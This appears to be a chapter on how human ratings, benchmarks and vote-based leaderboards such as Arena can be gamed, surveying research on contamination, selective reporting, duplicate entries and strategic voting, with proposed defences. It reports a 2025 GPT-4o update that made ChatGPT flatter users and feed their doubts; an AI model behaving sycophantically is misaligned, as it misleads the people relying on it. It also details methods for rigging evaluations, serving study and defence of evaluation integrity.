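Users' ratings have already contributed to sycophancy in a deployed model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a training signal, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also made other changes, so the votes may have been only part of the cause. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it.

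Users shifted the model without planning to, by individually voting for pleasant answers. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it, but those tests relied partly on the same kind of votes, so the results were good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. A developer who trains on users' approval needs a test that measures something other than approval.

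One determined user can also have an effect, at least on small models. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who had no special access and voted for answers containing false claims. Even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary votes, about 100 of these votes raised a model's rate of choosing the false claim on multiple-choice questions about financial news from 34 to 73 percent.

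The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. For invented facts and false news, it mostly reverted to what it had learned before. Even when half of 10,000 votes were false, only 16 percent of its answers repeated the claims. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60 percent of answers after 200 false votes among 2,000. Hillel and colleagues tested models with 7 billion parameters, without the filters a commercial developer might use. Limiting how many votes one person can cast on a subject would be a sensible precaution.

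### Paid to be quick

Most paid annotators have no stake in what the model says, but they benefit from finishing quickly. If a comparison pays 20 cents, someone who spends a minute on each earns $12 an hour, while someone who clicks after ten seconds earns $72.

Hidden test questions with known answers are a common check. If workers must get eight of ten right, someone who guesses passes about 5 percent of the time, and a careful worker who is right 90 percent of the time fails about 7 percent of the time. These tests suit facts better than opinions, because a worker with an unusual but honest opinion fails them.

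Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other has the same weakness as peer prediction. Hao and Duan show that raters can gain influence by copying the likely majority.

Ordinary users have no contract, and test questions aren't practical for them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests showing them answers from two models, one known to be better. If attentive users choose the better model 80 percent of the time, someone who chooses it in only 10 of 20 comparisons is probably not paying attention. This check won't catch raters who answer honestly on every subject except the one they care about.

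Careless answers can skew results as well as add noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing them also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. But people can be inconsistent because they have no settled opinion, so removing them may also change whose views count.

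Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* that relying on money alone can reduce quality, though they also cite several studies behind the view that paying more brings more effort and better work. In a classic experiment they describe, preschool children who already enjoyed drawing were less likely to draw in their free time after receiving a promised reward, and their rewarded drawings were slightly worse. Santy and colleagues think a similar loss of interest can start a cycle on data platforms, in which the platform adds bonuses and controls and workers respond by looking for shortcuts, such as having a chatbot do the task. Splitting work into tiny repetitive pieces makes this worse.

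The argument is plausible for volunteers, but weaker for people who wouldn't compare chatbot answers for fun. Santy and colleagues rely mainly on psychology experiments and comparisons with sites like Wikipedia, and they don't test how different payments affect preference ratings. An operator could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning annotators to hourly pay, pay per rating, or longer and more varied tasks, then comparing how consistently each group judges repeated questions.

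### Choosing who rates what

The people who organise the ratings may have a stake too. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that organisers can steer a model by choosing who rates what, without anyone lying. Suppose Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political ones unsafe. If Alice rates health and Bob rates politics, the model learns to be stricter than if they had swapped, although each does the same amount of work either way.

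Liu, Guo and Conitzer used existing safety ratings from 104 people to test how much the choice of who rates which item can change the results. When they used past ratings to decide who judged which chatbot answers, the share of new answers that a model flagged as unsafe rose from 16 to 72 percent, even though each person's workload and the gender balance for each item stayed the same. The effect varied widely, and with a different split of the data the share rose only from 0 to 5 percent. For videos of road hazards, they could push predicted ratings up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. Making some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the effect.

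### Signs of strategic rating

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scores on one subject, moderate scores elsewhere | Exaggeration | Use a median, or count only which answer each rater prefers |
| A strong answer loses to plainly worse ones | Burying a rival | Check all of that rater's comparisons, not just those between the leaders |
| A few accounts cast most votes on a narrow subject | A campaign | Limit votes per person and retrain a test model without them |
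| Different verdicts when the same pair appears again | Haste, or no real opinion | Review pay and time per task, and allow "no preference" |
| Results change when raters are assigned at random | Steering by the organiser | Fix assignments by a published rule |
| One score per answer explains the votes poorly | Groups with different aims or instructions | Train and compare separate reward models |

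Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to measure the last sign. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and they calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers. This share was 89 percent for votes on helpfulness and 77 percent for votes on harmlessness, but only 53 percent when they mixed the two. A low share shows disagreement, which may be honest.

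An operator can distinguish honest disagreement from strategic answers by removing the incentive to exaggerate, as in the test for review sites. The operator picks a random half of the questions and truthfully tells raters that their answers to those questions won't affect the model. Suppose employees of a supplement company give pro-supplement answers an average of 9 out of 10 when the ratings count and 6 when they don't, while other raters give 6 both times. The employees are probably exaggerating. If they give 9 both times, they may sincerely like those answers, or they may have guessed the purpose of the test.

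## Running a fixed benchmark that developers train for

Benchmarks influence a model before raters judge its answers, because developers use them to decide what to train on. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers against known solutions or automatic checks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that Google and Meta chose the mix of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive experiments on benchmark scores. Developers are therefore more likely to train on text that raises scores on popular benchmarks.

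### Leaked questions, practice and selective reporting

A developer trains on the test set when the training data contain the benchmark's questions or answers. This can happen by accident, since web crawlers copy pages that list test questions. Developers can look for this contamination by comparing the training data with the test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

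Even a small overlap between training and test data can matter. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) notes that the developers of Tulu 3, an open model, excluded a training dataset if it overlapped with more than 2 percent of their tests. On a 500-question test, that rule alone would let ten leaked questions through. If a model gets all ten right but would have got only seven without the leak, its score rises by 0.6 points, which can reorder close rivals. Outsiders usually can't check for overlap. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, found that most models have no public overlap figures.

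Training on the test task means preparing a model for a benchmark's type of question without using the test questions themselves. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams before testing it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Comparing the training data with the test questions won't reveal this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider the practice malpractice. Like working through old exam papers, it can teach the subject or just the format.

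Selective reporting changes only what the public sees. A developer can publish only the benchmarks it wins, or the best of several runs. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that published scores in September 2026 made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better at agentic coding than OpenAI's GPT-6 and far better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Labs often disclose little about the prompts, tools and other settings used to produce such scores. Running every model with the same published settings would reveal which scores depended on flattering settings. Missing results are harder to notice unless developers announce in advance which tests they will report.

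### What equal practice revealed

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After that, they found no significant difference between newer and older models.

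The researchers could also recreate the gap by giving practice only to copies of the older models, then remove it by giving all the models more practice. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because newer models had no apparent advantage on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, until the researchers rewrote them as MMLU-style multiple choice. Memorising the answers should have helped before the rewriting too.

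Tune-before-test, or train-before-test, means giving every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) found that this makes rankings on different benchmarks agree more closely.

### Why developers keep preparing

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, ask how developers will respond to a benchmark's rules. In their Stackelberg game, the organiser moves first and decides how much to tune every model before the test, which may be not at all. The developers then choose, all at once, how much extra training to do for that benchmark. They know how good each model really is, but the organiser doesn't. Each developer's payoff is

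reward for its rank − cost of its extra training

The organiser gains if the final ranking matches the models' underlying quality, and pays for any tuning. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no developer can do better by changing only its own effort.

Suppose developer A's model would score 80 without extra training and developer B's would score 79. First place is worth 10 and second place 4, each extra point costs 1, and ties go to A. B can spend 1.1 to reach 80.1 and gain 6 by taking first place. A then spends 0.1 to draw level, B goes a little higher, and so on. B will never spend more than 6, so once A reaches 85, B does best by spending nothing. But A then doesn't need to spend 5 to beat a score of 79, so it stops too, and B can again overtake it for 1.1.

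Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible stable outcome is one where nobody does extra training, in which case the ranking is correct. It exists only if, for every model and the one just above it,

cost of overtaking ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

This condition is hard to meet when leading models have similar scores and first place attracts customers. The paper says in places that small reward gaps cause the instability, but its theorem shows that large ones do. The proof covers only cases where each developer settles on a fixed amount of effort. Developers might instead vary their effort unpredictably, which could be stable but would sometimes put the weaker model first.

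### How tuning before testing helps

Tuning works because extra training has diminishing returns. Suppose the organiser's tuning lifts A to 90 and B to 88, and each further tenth of a point now costs B 0.5. B would need to gain 2.1 points to overtake A, which would cost 10.5, more than the 6 it would earn. Neither developer does extra training, and A stays ahead.

Chen and colleagues illustrated this with five sizes of the model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, treating size as a stand-in for quality. The benchmark was Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each and fitted a curve to its scores. Without tuning, 18 extra steps were enough for one model to overtake another. If every model first received 3,000 steps, one of them would need at least 384,668 more steps, or about 3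 million examples, to change the ranking.

The figure comes from extending the fitted curves to more than a hundred times the length of the longest training run. The models also differed greatly in size, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real competitors would be closer in size. The exact number therefore means little, but the result is good evidence that tuning can make overtaking much harder.

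The theory makes three main assumptions about scores:

- With equal preparation, a better model scores higher.
- Extra preparation helps less and less, and scores eventually level off.
- The extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

Results on nine benchmarks fitted these assumptions, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, continued training couldn't raise a smaller model's score to match a larger one's, so there was nothing for tuning to deter.

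Even if all three hold, they guarantee only that tuning won't make overtaking easier. If training helps A and B equally, tuning might take them to 85 and 84, and overtaking would still take 1.1 units of effort. Tuning works best when the weaker model levels off at a lower score, so it may fail on an easy test where every model can eventually get nearly everything right.

Chen and colleagues give a rough formula for how much tuning is enough:

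steps of tuning ≈ (reward gap ÷ current cost of overtaking)^γ

Both quantities are in training steps, and γ is how fast the weaker model learns relative to the stronger one. With a reward gap of 1,000 steps, an overtaking cost of 13.7 and γ of 0.33, the answer is about 4 steps. If the two models learned equally fast, γ would be 1 and the answer would be 73 steps. The formula leaves out a constant, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

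Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that cancelling out the practice developers have already done generally takes much more tuning than this. The two findings are compatible, because discouraging future practice may take less tuning. An organiser who adopts the method for an existing benchmark has to cancel out past practice as well as discourage more of it.

A model's score also depends on which practice data it is tuned on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a maths test, varied by more than 16 percent depending on the source. In their alternative, the model practises on a single solved example, then on the test questions without their answers, earning a reward when it matches its own most common answer. Accuracy then varied by less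 than 1 percent depending on which example was chosen.

Before this treatment, fine-tuned versions of a Qwen maths model beat the original by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap nearly disappeared, although a version trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. So fine-tuning can add real ability as well as familiarity with a test.

Tuning before testing also requires the organiser to train every model, which is difficult when developers don't release the weights. A hospital that will use a model exactly as delivered cares about the model's score without tuning. Organisers with enough resources should publish scores with and without tuning.

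### Topping a benchmark with many tasks

A developer can reach first place on a benchmark by training on only part of the test set. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks this would take, assuming that the model then scores 100 percent on each task it was trained on.

Suppose a benchmark averages scores on 50 tasks, and the leading model averages 74 while another averages 70. The second model needs 50 × 4 = 200 more points in total to catch up. If its four lowest scores are 30, 40, 45 and 50, training on those tasks until it scores 100 on each adds 235 points, which is enough to take the lead.

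The table shows the number of tasks needed for the median model under four scoring rules. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks.

| Scoring rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Matches or beats each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task. It is harder to rig because raising a score from 30 to 100 counts no more than raising it to just above the best rival's. Without ties, it gives the same ranking as Borda count, under which raters can hurt a strong answer by ranking it below weaker ones. A developer who trains on test questions can't do this to a rival, because the training raises only its own model's scores.

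Win rates depend on which other models are in the comparison, so a developer might gain by entering extra models that beat a particular rival. HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, started with win rates, but its 2025 edition used average scores, partly because of this dependence.

Typical models also aren't the main concern. On MMLU, only three of the 22 models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer when ranked by average score, and only one could when ranked by win rate. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that requires the least effort can be computationally intractable under win rates, but this offers little protection in practice because standard software solved the problem for both benchmarks.

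### Whether bigger prizes make gaming worse

Developers can also spend effort on real improvements. In a contest model from April 2026, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, write expected performance as

result of creative effort (greater for abler contestants) + result of mechanistic effort (the same for everyone)

In one model of benchmark contests, contestants put in both creative effort, such as inventing a new algorithm, and mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings. A contestant is benchmark hacking when competition pushes their mechanistic effort above what they would choose alone. In the model, only contestants below a certain level of ability do this.

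The September version, *Performance Manipulation* (2026), adds evidence from nearly 1,500 scripts submitted to machine-learning competitions on Kaggle before ChatGPT was released. A language model counted the techniques in each script. Stronger contestants used about 50 percent more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. In the paper's theoretical model, once AI is good enough at mechanistic work, everyone relies on it and scores no longer show who is able.

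Qiu and colleagues recommend prizes that rise more steeply towards the top ranks, because these encourage creative effort. Chen and colleagues' theorem implies the opposite, since large gaps in reward between ranks encourage developers to keep overtaking each other. The conclusions differ because Chen and colleagues treat each model's quality as fixed, so extra effort is wasted, whereas Qiu and colleagues let contestants improve it. Steep prizes therefore make more sense for a year-long competition than for a leaderboard where developers polish finished models. Most benchmark organisers can't choose how steep the rewards are, because these come from customers and publicity.

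### Luck at the top

A model can also lead because the questions happened to suit it. Suppose ten models would each get 75 percent right in the long run. On a 500-question test, chance typically moves each score by about 2 points. If these chance shifts are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 78 on average, though the model that earned it is no better than the rest. This effect, called the winner's curse, is smaller when models tend to fail the same questions, as real ones often do.

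Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck inflates the winner's score on a benchmark. In *SOTA or Luck?*, they draw many random samples of the benchmark's tasks and rank the models on each one. They measure how far the winner's score on each sample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark, then scale the result down because the samples are smaller than the benchmark. To check the method, they picked winners using half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, correcting for the estimated inflation reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

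A correction lowered the two leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. The benchmark couldn't reliably rank the top 13 of the 173 models against each other.

The correction doesn't cover contamination or selective reporting, and a developer can turn luck into gaming by testing ten near-identical versions and publishing only the best. New questions can help an organiser work out why a model leads:

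| Reason for the lead | On new questions of the same type | On new questions after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Tends to disappear | Tends to disappear |
| Training on the test set | Shrinks, often by more than luck can explain | Shrinks |
| Training on the test task | Mostly remains | Shrinks |
| A better model | Remains | Mostly remains |

### A benchmark its publisher abandoned

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies widely used it to show progress in programming. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into training data, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

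Flawed tests and contamination can make each other worse. If all the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, a model with no knowledge of the tests could score only about 70 percent, and a developer could exceed that only by learning which solutions the tests accept. A score well above 70 percent would be a warning sign of contamination. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, so it has a stake in which ones people trust.

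Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, requirements that the tests assume but don't state, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

### What an organiser can choose

| Choice | What it limits | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on the test set | Practice on similar questions; luck |
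| Fresh questions | Training on old test questions | Expensive; small batches increase luck |
| Limited submissions | Learning the answers from scores | Developers with several accounts |
| Noisy or coarse feedback | Learning the answers from scores | Hides small real improvements |
| Tuning before testing | Practice on the test task | Needs computing power, suitable data and access to models |
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts of interest and selective reporting | Relies on honesty or audits |

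If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every private question during the test. To protect them, the organiser has to run the model itself or get an enforceable promise that the developer will delete the questions.

Fresh questions avoid that problem, but luck affects scores more when the batch is small. Two of the benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' study had only 50 tasks, and their winners' scores needed corrections of 3.1 and 3.9 points. Halving the effect of luck takes about four times as many tasks.

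Someone can work out a test's answers from scores even when the questions are secret. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone submits 100 sets of random answers, flips every answer in the sets that score below 50 percent, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The resulting set should score about 60 percent, even though the person never read the questions. With ten submissions, it would score only about 53 percent.

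The organiser can also add random errors of about 5 points to the reported scores, which again limits an attacker with 100 submissions to about 53 percent. Identical submissions must always receive the same error, or the attacker can resubmit and average the errors out. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) recommends another option, the Ladder algorithm, which reports a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. A wide margin protects the answers better but hides real progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a one-point margin applied to the top score would have hidden more than half of the new records set in 2025.

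Disclosure should cover who paid for the benchmark, who has seen the questions and how many versions each developer tested. If a developer funded the benchmark and holds some of the questions, the organiser can score those questions separately. Suppose its model gets 80 percent on 300 questions it could have seen and 71 percent on 200 it couldn't, while rivals without access do equally well on both sets. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the organiser should rank that model by its score on the 200 unseen questions.

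## Running a leaderboard based on user votes

Some organisers avoid the problem of leaked questions by letting the public ask new ones. An arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. The best known, Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Developers can't simply memorise its questions, but they choose which models to enter, and anyone can write prompts and vote.

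### From votes to ranks

A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, and it draws a new pair after each vote. Under its current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard. Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as developers do for human feedback, and puts them on a scale where

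chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Leading models have very similar scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, gives the main ranking for the first week of September 2026. The top two models scored 1507 and 1505, with margins of error of 5 and 4 points. The 12th model scored 1489 and the 22nd scored 1480. By the formula, a 9-point lead means winning 51.3 percent of votes instead of 50, so a very slight advantage with voters could move a model up ten places.

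Those places are worth money to developers, and Arena has a commercial interest too. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Since September 2025, Arena has sold performance analyses based on its users' feedback to AI developers and other companies. Some of the companies whose models it ranks may therefore also be its customers.

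The prompts and votes can also become training data, so a dishonest vote can later affect products as well as rankings. When Arena tests developers' unreleased models, it shares conversations with the developers to help them improve those models. In February 2026, Arena announced that it had used more than 5 million votes to build Max, a system that sends each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well.

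### Picking the best of many private entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had tested ten, and academic laboratories had tested none. Developers could see the scores of their private versions and withhold the low ones. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

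A developer that publishes only its best score benefits from the winner's curse, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the highest of ten scores for identical copies of a model will be about 15 points too high on average. With a margin of 5 points, it will be about 4 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the two margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer can still benefit from the noise by publishing only the higher score.

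The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but in another they report about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

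Arena's figure of 11 points is a more believable estimate of the effect of luck alone, but it is still a large gain on a crowded leaderboard. In the September 2026 ranking, 11 more points would have moved the model in 22nd place above the one in 12th. New votes would eventually correct the score, but perhaps only after the publicity around the model's release had passed.

New votes don't remove a real difference between versions. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that did well on different tests, one scored 1059 and the other 1097. Some of that gap may be luck, but the rest would remain after more votes. Arena considers this a benefit because developers learn which of their models people like best. But voters may like things that don't make an answer better. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that the Llama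 4 version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison also notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better.

### Practising on users' prompts

Developers with more models on Arena receive more prompts from its users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. Private testing adds to the imbalance. When Cohere went from testing one private version to testing three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

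Old prompts are useful because people send them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January.

To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy got the same amount of training, but with a different share of Arena data. They then compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, using GPT-4o as the judge.

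| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The wins on ArenaHard more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so a 112 percent improvement there doesn't mean the same improvement with human voters. That is a fair objection to the number, but ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's, so the data would probably help on the real leaderboard too. MMLU tests different abilities from open-ended conversation, so the slight drop there doesn't prove that the model learned nothing useful.

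Arena can't tune closed models before testing them, but it could release the same prompts to every developer at the same time, after removing personal information.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena accepted some of the criticism in its reply, and its rules now differ from the recommendations as follows.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
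| Publish every private score | Developers can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena reports those results privately |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several, as capacity allows |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show users the pairs whose ranking is least certain | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
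| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes after its release. In its original reply, Arena promised this only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once, but the April 30, 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* already had the broader rule. If a developer publishes an early score, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, which would cover a case like Llama 4.

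These changes deal with lucky scores better than with unequal practice. A developer can still test many versions, collect the prompts each one receives, and say nothing about the versions that did badly.

Retiring models can change the ranking even if nobody cheats. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of prompts shifted from one type of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the four, because that model's score depended only on the earlier tasks. Arena's mix of prompts has also shifted. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. With a public list of retired models, people can see which ones have gone, but the list doesn't correct the scores.

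### Entering the same model twice

A developer can benefit from luck even without private tests, by entering the same model more than once. Suppose two developers have equally good models. Chance decides which one comes first, so each leads half the time. If one developer enters its model twice under different names, it has two of the three equal entries and leads about two-thirds of the time.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give the general formula. If n developers have equally good models and one enters k copies, its chance of leading is

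k ÷ (k + n − 1)

If one of ten equally matched developers enters five copies of its model instead of one, its chance of leading rises from 10 to about 36 percent. The copies also change the competition for everyone else, which can help or hurt the developer that entered them. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, this effect is too small to cancel the benefit of the extra chances. The proof applies to any model with a real chance of leading a category its developer cares about, such as open-weight models, as long as the developer isn't already sure to win.

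They then simulated Arena's leaderboards, treating the scores published on January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. One extra copy moved some models up by seven or more places. The gains were largest in specialised categories such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. The very best and worst models gained almost nothing, since they had fewer close rivals to overtake. Real voters disagree more than the simulated ones did, so the exact numbers could differ on the live site.

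### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. No model can then score higher than any model its developer ranked above it. This remedy doesn't require the operator to recognise copies.

Cohere, for example, couldn't have known which of its two identical copies would happen to score higher. If it had ranked the one that scored 1069 first, the scores would have stayed at 1069 and 1052. If it had ranked the other one first, both copies would have scored 1052. Cohere's best score would have averaged 1060.5, the same as it could expect from entering one copy. Without the rule, its best score would have been 1069 either way.

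The guarantee is approximate. With enough models and enough votes on each pair, any benefit from entering extra copies becomes as small as the operator likes, whatever rankings developers submit. In the simulations, entering extra copies gained almost nothing on average, although a few models still rose by up to about two places.

The method also makes the leaderboard more accurate when developers rank their models correctly, because their knowledge corrects some of the noise. In simulations, it still helped even when the developers' rankings contained many mistakes.

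However, developers may have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open one, and only the open one can win its category. If the company ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will drag the open one down, so the company would do better to rank the open model first. An operator can prevent this by applying the rule separately within each category, though two models might then appear in a different order in different categories. The operator could also ignore a developer's ranking wherever the votes already separate two models clearly.

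The most important gap in the proof is that it assumes all the models enter together. On a live leaderboard, a developer can enter one copy of a model, look at its score, then enter another and rank it higher, repeating this until a copy scores well by luck. The operator can't force new models to the bottom of a developer's ranking, because a real successor is usually better than the models before it. A limit on new entries per month would at least slow the developer down.

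### Strategic votes, rivals and prompts

Private testing and copying exploit chance. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways to manipulate a ranking on purpose, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. All three rely on the link between the Bradley-Terry model and Borda count, which makes a model's position depend on contests between other models.

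In strategic voting, someone votes for the target model whenever it appears and for the worse answer whenever it doesn't, which lowers strong rivals in the ranking. With up to 10,000 added votes, this rule raised models by up to 15 places. A slower method, which calculated the most useful vote each time, raised them by up to 20. Gains of two or three places needed fewer than 2,000 votes.

A voter trying to manipulate a model's ranking has to recognise its answers, and anonymity gives less protection than it seems to. Arena filters out answers that name the model, so Fleisig and colleagues tried to identify open-weight models by measuring how likely each was to have written a given answer. When a quarter of the answers came from the target model, more than 80 percent of their most confident attributions to it were correct, for nearly every open-weight model. For closed models, they compared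 the answer with a new one from the target and were right 40 to 50 percent of the time.

Strategic nomination means adding other models to the leaderboard to raise the target model's rank. Suppose models A and B each win 50 percent of votes against each other. A beats C in 70 percent of votes and D in 55 percent, while B beats C in 55 percent and D in 75 percent. If the leaderboard ranks models by average win rate, B leads with 60 percent to A's 58.3. If someone then adds a second copy of C and voters' preferences stay the same, A's average rises to 61.25 percent and B's falls to 58.75, which puts A ahead.

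Adding ten copies of the most helpful model raised one target from 19th place to 4th, the largest gain. Most gains were between one and seven places.

In strategic prompting, a developer's supporters ask the kinds of questions their favored model handles well, then vote honestly. Prompting in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and the largest gain was again 15 places. Choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics worked nearly as well, so an operator can't stop strategic prompting just by watching for unusual languages.

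Combining nomination with prompting raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. The largest rises were among unusually vulnerable models, such as those ranked just below a cluster of close rivals.

The gains from prompting may also be smaller in practice. Fleisig and colleagues added copies of existing contests, and a language could qualify with as few as 20 contests. Copying 20 results hundreds of times also copies any luck in them, so someone who wrote thousands of new prompts in a model's best language might get less favorable results. The gains tended to be larger for models whose best language had fewer contests, as one would expect if luck contributed.

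Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to move a live ranking, for ethical reasons. They found that the number of votes needed to move a model grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes on the leaderboard, but they tested this only up to twice the size of their dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as their dataset. If the pattern holds, the 2,000 votes that moved a model by two or three places would become 100,000. At 20 cents each, the cost would rise from $400 to $20,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Getting that many votes past Arena's bot detection would be harder. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have vote counts closer to the ones tested.

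### Comparing the defences

No single defence covers all of these methods.

| Defence | Mainly limits | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| New votes after release | Lucky private scores | Versions tuned to voters' tastes |
| Limits on entries per developer | Private selection, copies and nomination | Companies that cooperate |
| Developers' own rankings | Copies entered together | Copies entered one after another |
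| Verified voters | One person voting many times | Organised groups |
| Balanced prompt groups | Floods of prompts that favour one model | Strategic votes spread across groups |
| Harmonic weighting | The largest gains from nomination | Small gains |

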